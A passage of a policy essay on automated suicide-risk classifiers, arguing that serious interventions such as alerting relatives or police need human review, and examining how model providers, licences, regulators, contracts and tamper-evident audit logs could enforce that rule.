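Prohibiting automated intervention can also harm people. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot Rottenberg would have confided in someone and might still be alive.

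ChatGPT did suggest professional help and the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg called. Her death gives serious reason to doubt that providing a helpline number is enough. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess them.

Rottenberg's case isn't a reason to send alerts without human review. She wrote to the chatbot over several months, so a delay of an hour or even a day would probably have mattered little. Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her, but one approved by a person would have had much the same chance as an automatic one.

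The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its law, allege in their complaint against OpenAI that the company's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that no flag ended a conversation or brought in anyone who could help. OpenAI denies claims of this kind. If the allegation is true, the failure would have been that nobody reviewed the flags. A reviewer would have had an unusually easy decision, since repeated flags on one person are much stronger evidence than a single ambiguous message.

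A ban on acting without human review can contribute to deaths if a company treats it as permission to do nothing. The easiest way to comply with such a ban alone is to collect risk scores and ignore them, so a rule against automatic alerts should also require companies to have someone read the most serious flags.

### Does software only have to beat worried friends?

Police already visit people because a relative, roommate or neighbour is worried. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, the legal scholar Toomey calls this system a crapshoot, because friends miss things, don't want to get involved, or panic when a student hasn't called home. Toomey, who once worked for Cornell University's police, thinks most welfare checks involve no imminent risk. He argues that Facebook's algorithm would be an improvement even if it were only slightly better than these reports.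 He also argues that sending police to someone in danger is an emergency response, which shouldn't have to meet the standards of medicine.

He is right that the proper comparison is with what happens now, not with perfection. But software adds to the friends' calls rather than replacing them, so each extra visit has to be worthwhile on its own. If a visit is worthwhile only when the flag has at least a 20% chance of being right, and the software's flags are right 4% of the time, the extra visits aren't justified, even if some friends are wrong just as often.

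A friend's call also gets some human review. A dispatcher can ask what the person wrote, whether they have been in danger before and where they are now. In Allegheny County, an official decides whether to approve a relative's request for an assessment, and turns some down. An automatic alert would reach the police without this kind of review.

Toomey admits he has no idea how well Facebook's algorithm works, and Facebook didn't track the outcomes of its calls. Without this information, neither he nor his opponents can show which system is better.

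### When there is no reviewer, or the user doesn't want one

A small company with a journalling app has no night shift, and even a large one may have nobody on duty at night who reads Tamil. Requiring human review in these cases could delay any action until morning.

In the meantime, software can do plenty without a reviewer and without telling anyone else. It can offer a helpline, ask the user what they meant, or suggest a message to a friend, as Trusted Contact does before anyone at OpenAI has read the case. California's SB 243 relies on software to make most of the referrals it requires. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act like "gatekeepers", members of the public who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it.

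If a user presses a button to call for help, the software can connect them to it immediately, because the user has made the decision. But a company that wants to send police to people who haven't asked for help should pay staff to check each case first, as it would have to pay for any other safety measure.

Some people prefer an automated system because nobody else is reading. Among the Koko users who doubted they would use a crisis service, 53% just wanted to chat, more than 40% didn't want anyone to call the police, and about 20% didn't trust professionals. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that chatbots appeal to people who feel they would be a burden to others.

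Privacy from human reviewers is a good reason to let software help people on its own, but not to let it raise the alarm, since an alert tells another person anyway. A service could let adults opt out of human review if they also give up any serious intervention. The drawback of respecting that choice is that some of them would be in danger and would get less help.

### Why a firm rule

The case for a firm rule is that companies are badly placed to estimate p, B and C for each action, and that wrong estimates have large consequences. Without such a rule, companies could make these estimates themselves and automate every action that passed the formula.

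A faulty update to an automated system repeats the same mistake for everyone, while a friend who misreads a post causes one needless visit. In the earlier illustration, raising the false-flag rate from 3.1% to 4.1% would wrongly flag about 10,000 more people a week for every million users, and nobody receiving a single alert would be able to see the pattern.

Companies also misjudge their own systems. In the audit of Ash, the chatbot did far worse on standard tests than in real conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues conclude that tests can misestimate how a system performs in use. The comparison made their product look safer, but a detector tuned on tidy examples could just as well do worse in real use than on tests.

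Even a sound estimate goes out of date when the model changes. On ten test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. Rein and colleagues found that Muse Spark's score fell from 88.4% in version 1.2 to 84.9% in version 1.3. These tests measured replies rather than alerts, and Slingshot, the company behind the first study, competes with OpenAI for some users, but the results show that a newer version can be worse. A company that builds its classifier on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

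The alert threshold can change gradually even if the model stays the same. Managers will want to lower it after a death in the news and raise it when the queue grows too long. The pressure probably favours more alerts, because lawsuits so far mostly accuse companies of doing too little, and a person frightened by a needless visit is less likely to sue. Each small adjustment may seem reasonable, but after a year the system may be very different from the one the company tested.

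Another concern is who answers for a bad outcome. Zainab Iftikhar, who led a study of chatbots acting as therapists, points out in HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026) that human therapists face governing boards and malpractice claims, while chatbot counsellors have no established equivalent. Requiring a person to approve each serious action doesn't fix this, and a company can use that person as a scapegoat. But it does mean that someone made each decision at a known time and can explain why.

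It also makes compliance easier for outsiders to check, because an investigator can tell from the company's logs whether a person approved an alert before it went out. Determining whether the company was right to think that p exceeded C ÷ (B + C) could take months of expert testimony.

The rule blocks any system accurate enough to act alone, but the burden of human review is smallest where automation would work best. Automation is best suited to services with a high base rate and plenty of context, such as clinics and moderated support groups, and these tend to have staff on duty already. Cerebral's specialists needed a minute or less per flag. Review is slowest and most expensive on general platforms, where the flags are also least reliable.

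### Approval and consent as alternatives

A regulator could instead approve systems one at a time, much as Marks wanted for Facebook's programme. This would be fairer than a ban to companies with good systems, and it would force companies to produce evidence they currently don't publish.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that the same model may be worth using for one intervention or group of patients but not for another. A regulator would therefore have to approve each model for a specific threshold, action and population, and decide again after each significant update. To measure B, the regulator would need trials of patients' outcomes, which were apparently still missing in 2024. Approval is a reasonable basis for an exception in a clinic, but today almost nothing would qualify for the more serious actions.

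Advance consent addresses what the formula leaves out. An adult who knows that most alerts may be mistaken may still prefer to worry their sister with ten false alerts than have her miss a real crisis. They are in effect choosing B and C for themselves, and nobody is better placed to do so. If the sister also agrees, an automatic alert to her is much easier to defend than one that neither of them asked for.

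But only people who find the option can consent, and NPR had trouble finding OpenAI's. Toomey suspects that people who opt out are much more likely to be suicidal than people who opt in, though he bases this on reasoning, not data. Consent can also mean very little. Koko's users entered its trial under the general terms they had accepted on joining. Someone who ticks a box while setting up an account hasn't thought about police being sent to their home, and a teenager may have no real choice if a parent sets up the account.

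Consent cannot make a police visit safe either. A person can accept the risk to themselves, but officers sent to thousands of false alarms are unavailable for other emergencies.

### How wide the prohibition should be

The prohibition is justified if it is limited to serious actions. A ban that also covered helpline messages would take away inexpensive help to prevent a trivial harm. The table shows how the arguments above apply to the main actions.

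| Action | Can software act alone? |
|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | Yes, if the user can dismiss it |
| Changing a chatbot's reply | Yes, if the chatbot keeps talking to the person |
| Reordering a review queue | Yes, if staff still reach the cases at the bottom |
| Removing copies of material a person has already judged | Yes, if the match is close |
| Hiding suspected encouragement of suicide | Briefly, while a person checks it |
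| Removing a possible plea for help, or suspending its author | No |
| Alerting a contact the user chose | Only if an adult has knowingly agreed to alerts without review |
| Alerting a parent or another relative | No |
| Sending police or starting an involuntary admission | No |

Of the automated actions rejected here, alerting a parent comes closest to being justified. Most parents would want to know, and most would respond kindly. But the company can't tell which parents won't, and the teenager usually can't cancel the alert. Meta and OpenAI both promise human review of these alerts, so prohibiting fully automated ones would require little beyond what the companies say they already do.

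The hardest case is an attempt under way when no reviewer is available. p may be far above 20%, and a delay of a few minutes can be fatal. But an exception for emergencies would rely on the software to identify them, and a company could soon label many of its flags urgent. It would be better to require any service that refers people to the police to keep a reviewer on duty at all hours. If that reviewer can't be reached, the software can still prompt the person, and anyone watching, to call the emergency services.

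## How the restrictions are enforced

To enforce a ban on acting without human review, a provider has to find out that a customer is breaking it, then withdraw something the customer needs. Both depend mostly on where the model runs.

Suppose a small firm runs a discussion forum for students and uses a suicide-risk classifier to automatically delete any post that scores above 0.7, before anyone at the firm has read it. The firm could pay to use a model on a provider's servers, download a model whose licence restricts its use, or download one with no restrictions. In all three cases, a student who posts "I can't do this any more" may find the post deleted, but the model's developer has a different amount of power over the firm in each.

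The large providers' policies don't clearly forbid automatic removal of posts. For simplicity, this example assumes that the provider interprets its policy as covering posts that may be pleas for help.

### A model on the provider's servers

The firm's software sends each post to the provider's model with an instruction to rate the suicide risk. The model returns a score, and the software deletes the post or leaves it up. The provider sees the post and the score, but not whether the software deletes the post.

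Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a page for developers who use the company's Gemini models, describes the monitoring in most detail. Automated systems scan requests for violations such as harassment and dangerous content. If a project keeps looking suspicious, authorised employees may examine it and confirm or correct what the software found. Google keeps prompts and replies for 55 days for this purpose, including those from distressed students.

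Some business customers could avoid part of this monitoring. According to a 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* documentation, Google logged suspect prompts for up to 30 days but let customers ask to opt out. A firm that handles posts about suicide has a good privacy reason to ask, but Google would then have less evidence if something went wrong.

OpenAI monitors use with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Anthropic also monitors its customers' use. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic decides whether to warn a developer based on thresholds of violations across their entire account.

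These methods are much better at detecting harmful content than at detecting that no person reviews the model's decisions. The forum's requests might attract attention because so many of them mention suicide, but an employee who looked into them would find posts followed by risk scores, just as they would with a careful crisis service. The two differ in what happens on the customer's own servers. Even if the forum's operator let the model issue the delete command, the provider couldn't tell whether the operator's software held the command until a person approved it.

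Anthropic's thresholds work well for spam, where each message is visibly a violation. The forum's requests look harmless individually, so the violation count could stay at zero no matter how many posts the firm deleted.

A provider is therefore most likely to learn about the missing reviewer from a person, such as a student whose post disappeared or a moderator who has left the firm. It can then ask the firm directly. Google's first listed step is to email the customer to understand its use and look for ways to bring it into line with the policy, which seems right for a firm that may not have known the rule.

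If that fails, the penalties get heavier. OpenAI can warn a customer, suspend the account temporarily or close it, for example if violations continue after a warning. Anthropic can also slow or limit a customer's access. Google can limit or suspend use of Gemini and, as a last resort, end the customer's access to Gemini and other Google services.

All three companies let customers appeal. OpenAI asks customers for information about the account's activity and why they think the decision was a mistake. Anthropic lets members of a paused organisation request a review, though it warns that replies are taking longer than usual. The forum's best evidence in an appeal would be a record that a person approved each removal, but it has no such record.

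Closing the account works immediately because it cuts off the scores. If the forum also used them to show a helpline message, that would stop too. The firm could then move to a competing provider, which may never learn why the account was closed.

### No public example

In the accounts of enforcement they publish on these pages, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention penalising a customer for acting on a suicide-risk score without review. They may have issued private warnings, but there is no public example to deter a developer who is tempted to ignore the rule.

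The available figures are too general to show how often Anthropic bans accounts over suicide-risk systems. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about 11%, up from about 3%. The company doesn't break these numbers down by type of use, so they could include many suicide-risk systems or none. Most of the bans could well be for spam or for users in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

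Developers had disclosed even less two years earlier. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found little information about how the developers enforced them. Klyman cited a review of 14 developers' transparency reports, in which ten developers gave some general details about enforcement and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google had reported taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

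OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, according to its policy changelog, and could have used the registration form to ask about human review, including who reads a flagged post and when. It then switched to automated and manual monitoring, which can't reveal this. OpenAI still requires advance approval for law enforcement uses and for companies that give others direct access to its models. If it also required approval for suicide-risk scoring, it would at least have each customer's written description of the review process, and a false description would be a clear reason to close the account.

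### A download with conditions

In the next version, the firm downloads the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs the model on its own computers. The developer no longer sees any posts or scores. It can control who gets the weights and on what terms, but has little control over what happens afterwards.

MindGuard, for example, has unusually strict terms. To download it from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, people must log in, agree to share their contact details and accept conditions, a process called gated access. The model card, Sword Health's *MindGuard-8B*, limits the model to non-commercial research and requires "appropriate human clinical oversight" in any application. Sword Health also disclaims liability for harm from wrong classifications or a lack of oversight, and makes users responsible for how they use the model.

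If the forum is a business, using MindGuard would break these terms even if a psychologist read every post. Using it without a reviewer would be a second violation. Moderating individual posts would also be a poor use of the model, because it works best on longer conversations and Sword Health advises against using it on single messages. Farinhas and colleagues suggest using its flags to change a chatbot's tone, show crisis resources or bring in a person. Deleting posts suppresses what users express, which the researchers warn can itself be a safety failure in mental health.

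The oversight requirement has a weaker legal basis than its wording suggests. Sword Health uses a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which forbids commercial use but doesn't mention human oversight. The company adds the oversight rule in a separate disclaimer, which a court might treat as part of what users agreed to. The ban on commercial use would probably be easier to enforce.

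Sword Health's card showed more than 12,000 downloads in a month. Even if the company had contact details for everyone who downloaded the model, it would need many staff to find out what each person was doing with it. If it discovered the forum, it could sue the firm or demand that it stop, but it couldn't switch off the copy on the firm's server.

The terms also seem at odds with the purpose of the release. Sword Health, Farinhas and colleagues' company, describes the release as open-sourcing in its announcement and says it hopes to help the industry build safer systems. A commercial mental health app could learn from the published test data and methods, but it couldn't legally run the model to protect its users.

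### Agreements about data

Some researchers restrict access to text that others could use to build a classifier. One gated repository on Hugging Face holds therapy-style text and related material. Applicants must agree to use it only for non-commercial research, education or evaluation. They may not use it for clinical decisions, or in any live system that deals with vulnerable people, "without appropriate clinical oversight". They also promise to store the material securely and not to share it or try to identify anyone in it.

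An agreement like this protects the people who wrote the text as well as those whose risk a classifier might later be used to predict. Developers also see it before they have built anything, when their plans are easiest to change. But the repository's owner promises to approve most requests quickly and probably can't check what applicants do. The owner can revoke access, which prevents another download but doesn't delete the copy an applicant already has.

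The restrictions can also be lost when someone trains a model on the data, because whoever publishes the model chooses a new licence for it. The operators of a forum that downloads the model may never learn that the original data came with a rule about human oversight.

### Rules about behaviour

Many licences for downloadable models contain behavioural use clauses, which forbid particular uses, such as harassment or fraud. A clause could require human review before anyone acts on a suicide-risk score. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face and found behavioural use clauses in the licences of 12.1% of them. The team also runs an online tool for writing such licences, which people used to create more than 300 in 14 months.

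McDuff and colleagues say the tools for checking compliance with the clauses are severely lacking. Software can scan a company's published code and find that it uses a certain model, but is less able to detect what the company does with the model's output. They suggest more public reporting of violations, and methods such as watermarks that help trace a model's output to its source. Watermarks wouldn't help with the forum, because a deleted post carries no trace of the model that scored it.

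Developers also face legal obstacles to enforcing these licences. Klyman pointed out in 2024 that the licences rely on copyright, and that it was unclear whether copyright protects a trained model. A developer might be unable to sue someone who got the model from another user. Klyman found that developers of downloadable models banned slightly more uses on average than developers of closed models (24.5 compared with 20). One of his explanations is that developers have little to lose by adding bans they can't enforce.

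Newer work also describes limits to what licences can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the enforceability of licence terms for downloadable models as "often limited" and treats access to the weights as the more pressing concern. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that responsible-use licences can't control later harms by themselves and should supplement other kinds of oversight.

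The clauses may still have some effect. Klyman expects most companies to comply because they want to avoid legal trouble, and most users don't want to do anything forbidden. If the forum has investors and a lawyer, a clear clause might be enough to make it hire a reviewer. A hobbyist who runs a forum alone is less likely to read the licence.

### How terms get lost

A firm can obey a licence clause only if it knows the clause exists. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licences as developers turn data into models and models into applications. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that used popular models, checked that the code ran the models, and compared the licences at each step.

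By the team's rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the terms of the model's licence. In most of these cases, the application's developer had replaced a licence written for AI models, often with limits on use, with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with such licences kept a licence of the same kind. Terms were also lost between data and model, as only about 21% of models built from data with a non-commercial licence had a non-commercial licence themselves.

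The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the team counted violations. Two older methods of comparing licences found violations in only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those methods miss the conditions in AI licences, including the common requirement to pass the terms on. That is a good reason to prefer their figure, but failing to pass on a rule isn't the same as breaking it, as when a homework app drops its model's licence but harms no one.

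The bigger danger is that the next user may not learn that human review is required. Suppose a developer adapts a classifier that requires human review and publishes the result under a permissive licence. The student forum then downloads this version, reads the licence carefully and finds no mention of reviewers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that adapted models on Hugging Face often have similarly looser licences than the models they came from.

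Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications by choosing a different licence. A hosting site could also copy the original conditions onto the page of every adapted model, which would at least make them hard to miss.

### A model with no conditions

In the last version, the firm doesn't need to ignore any terms. It uses *suicidality*, a classifier that the developer sentinet released on Hugging Face under a CC0 label. This means sentinet has given up copyright as far as the law allows, so anyone may use the model for any purpose. The model takes up only 438 megabytes, so an ordinary computer can run it. Even if sentinet disapproved of the forum's system, it could not revoke the firm's right to use the model.

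Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, released its suicide prevention guardrail in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use the software for. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the licence's wording leaves "no doctrinal room" for such limits. The paper also found that 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined had permissive licences. A developer who wants to require human review therefore has to choose another licence, and many users may prefer a competing model without the requirement.

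Mila's guardrail is less worrying than a classifier of people because its main job is to catch dangerous chatbot replies before users see them, and blocking a reply doesn't send anyone to a user's home. The forum could still misuse it to screen students' posts, probably with poor results, and the licence wouldn't prevent that.

The case for openness is still strong. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* explains that Mila released the tool early so that the people who would use, encounter and study it could help improve it. Mila had already consulted clinicians and held a hackathon with Canadian suicide helplines. Outside researchers can test an open model in languages its makers don't speak. A helpline can run it without sending callers' messages to a technology company, and can keep the version it tested instead of accepting a provider's updates.

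Restrictive terms also tend to exclude careful companies more than careless ones. MindGuard's licence bars commercial use even by a telehealth company with crisis specialists on duty, but it won't stop a firm that ignores licences. Such a firm also has plenty of alternatives. Sword Health built MindGuard from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family, which McDuff and colleagues list among the families without behavioural clauses, so someone with enough data could train a similar classifier without being bound by Sword Health's terms.

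The table compares the developer's position in the three versions.

| | Hosted model | Download with conditions | Download without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the developer see? | Posts and scores, but not the review or deletion | Who requested the file, if access is gated | At most, the number of downloads |
| What can it withdraw? | Access to the model, immediately | Permission to use the model, but not the file | Nothing |
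| How would it learn of a missing reviewer? | Probably from a complaint | Probably from a complaint | Perhaps from a complaint, but it couldn't act on it |

Releasing a model openly weakens enforcement less than it first appears, because even a provider that hosts the model usually can't see whether anyone reviewed a post. The provider mainly loses the power to cut off a firm after a complaint. That power matters most when the firm sends alerts to parents or the police, because a day's delay in stopping it could lead to many more needless visits.

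### Pressure from outside

Regulators, courts and buyers can deal with the firm directly, so it doesn't matter to them where the model came from.

| Lever | What can it detect? | Whom can it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | A lot once they investigate, little before | Any firm under their jurisdiction |
| Lawsuits | A lot, but usually only after harm | Firms that an injured person can identify and sue |
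| Procurement contracts | A lot, if the buyer can inspect the system | Only suppliers that want the contract |
| Independent audits | The most, including what happened before each action | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the firm to act on them |
| Review logs | The order and timing of decisions, but not how carefully people made them | Nobody by themselves |

European regulators would have the best starting point for enforcement. If the forum has users in the EU, the firm would have to tell a student that software removed the post, a fact that a model provider can't see. A data protection authority can also demand records and, for breaches of the rules on automated decisions, impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

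The automatic removal is easier to detect here than to punish. Such removals are generally legal in the EU, so the authority would have to show that losing the post significantly affected the student, or that the firm had no right to infer something about the student's health. The authority is also unlikely to investigate a small forum unless someone complains.

Governments could instead require model providers to enforce their own policies. Klyman noted in 2024 that neither the EU's AI Act nor American companies' voluntary commitments required this. China's rules did require providers to warn users who engage in illegal activity, limit what they can do or suspend their service. A similar duty for suicide-risk scoring would put more pressure on hosted providers, but they would still need a way to learn whether customers review the flags.

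Lawsuits can uncover facts that monitoring misses, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. But lawsuits are a weak remedy for removed posts. In the United States, federal law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what they remove, and a student whose post was removed may never be able to prove that a friend would have answered it. The harm is clearer when a needless police visit ends in an injury. Model developers also try to pass the risk on. Sword Health disclaims responsibility, and Klyman quotes a licence for Meta's Llama models that requires users to cover claims against Meta arising from their use of the models.

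Purchase contracts are a more practical way to enforce the restrictions on systems that schools and hospitals buy. Before signing, a university could require the firm to have a person approve each removal, keep records and let the university inspect them. The buyer also sees some of the results. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, could judge that most of its alerts from Gaggle were non-issues because its own staff dealt with them. A contract can require regular counts of such alerts and let the buyer leave if the supplier performs badly. But it doesn't affect a forum that students join on their own.

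An auditor with access to the code can check whether the delete command waits for a person's approval, which everyone else has to infer. They can also place agreed test posts on the forum and time how quickly they are deleted. If a post disappears within a second, nobody read it first. A delay of ten minutes proves much less, since the software may have waited that long before deleting the post automatically.

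### What a log can prove

The most useful evidence is a log that records when the software flagged a post, when a reviewer opened it, what the reviewer decided and when the action took effect. These two invented entries show why the order of these events matters.

| Event | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the post | 02:14:05 | 02:14:05 |
| Reviewer opens it | 02:16:40 | 09:30:00 |
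| Reviewer approves removal | 02:18:10 | 09:30:02 |
| Post disappears | 02:18:11 | 02:14:06 |

The firm could truthfully claim that a person reviewed both posts, but only the reviewer of post A could have prevented its removal. Post B had been removed more than seven hours before anyone opened it, and the reviewer then spent two seconds on it.

A larger set of entries can reveal reviewers who have too little time. Someone who approves 2,000 removals in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each on average, even without a break. That pace is a good reason for an auditor to read a sample, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since some posts are short and obvious. Timestamps can't show whether a reviewer understood a post or just left it open without reading it.

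The firm also writes its own log, and can change it after a complaint. To make such changes detectable, it can compute a short code, called a hash, from each batch of entries and immediately send the code to an outside organisation. If someone later edits an entry, the batch will produce a code that doesn't match the one sent. The firm could enter false times in the first place, so an auditor still needs to compare the log with test posts, staff rotas and the times when users saw their posts disappear.

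Keeping these records creates a privacy problem, because a complete log is a list of students the software flagged as suicidal. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping only case numbers, times and decisions in the main log, and storing the posts separately for a shorter period. An auditor could then check, without reading the posts, whether approval came before removal, but would still have to read some of them to judge whether the decisions were right.
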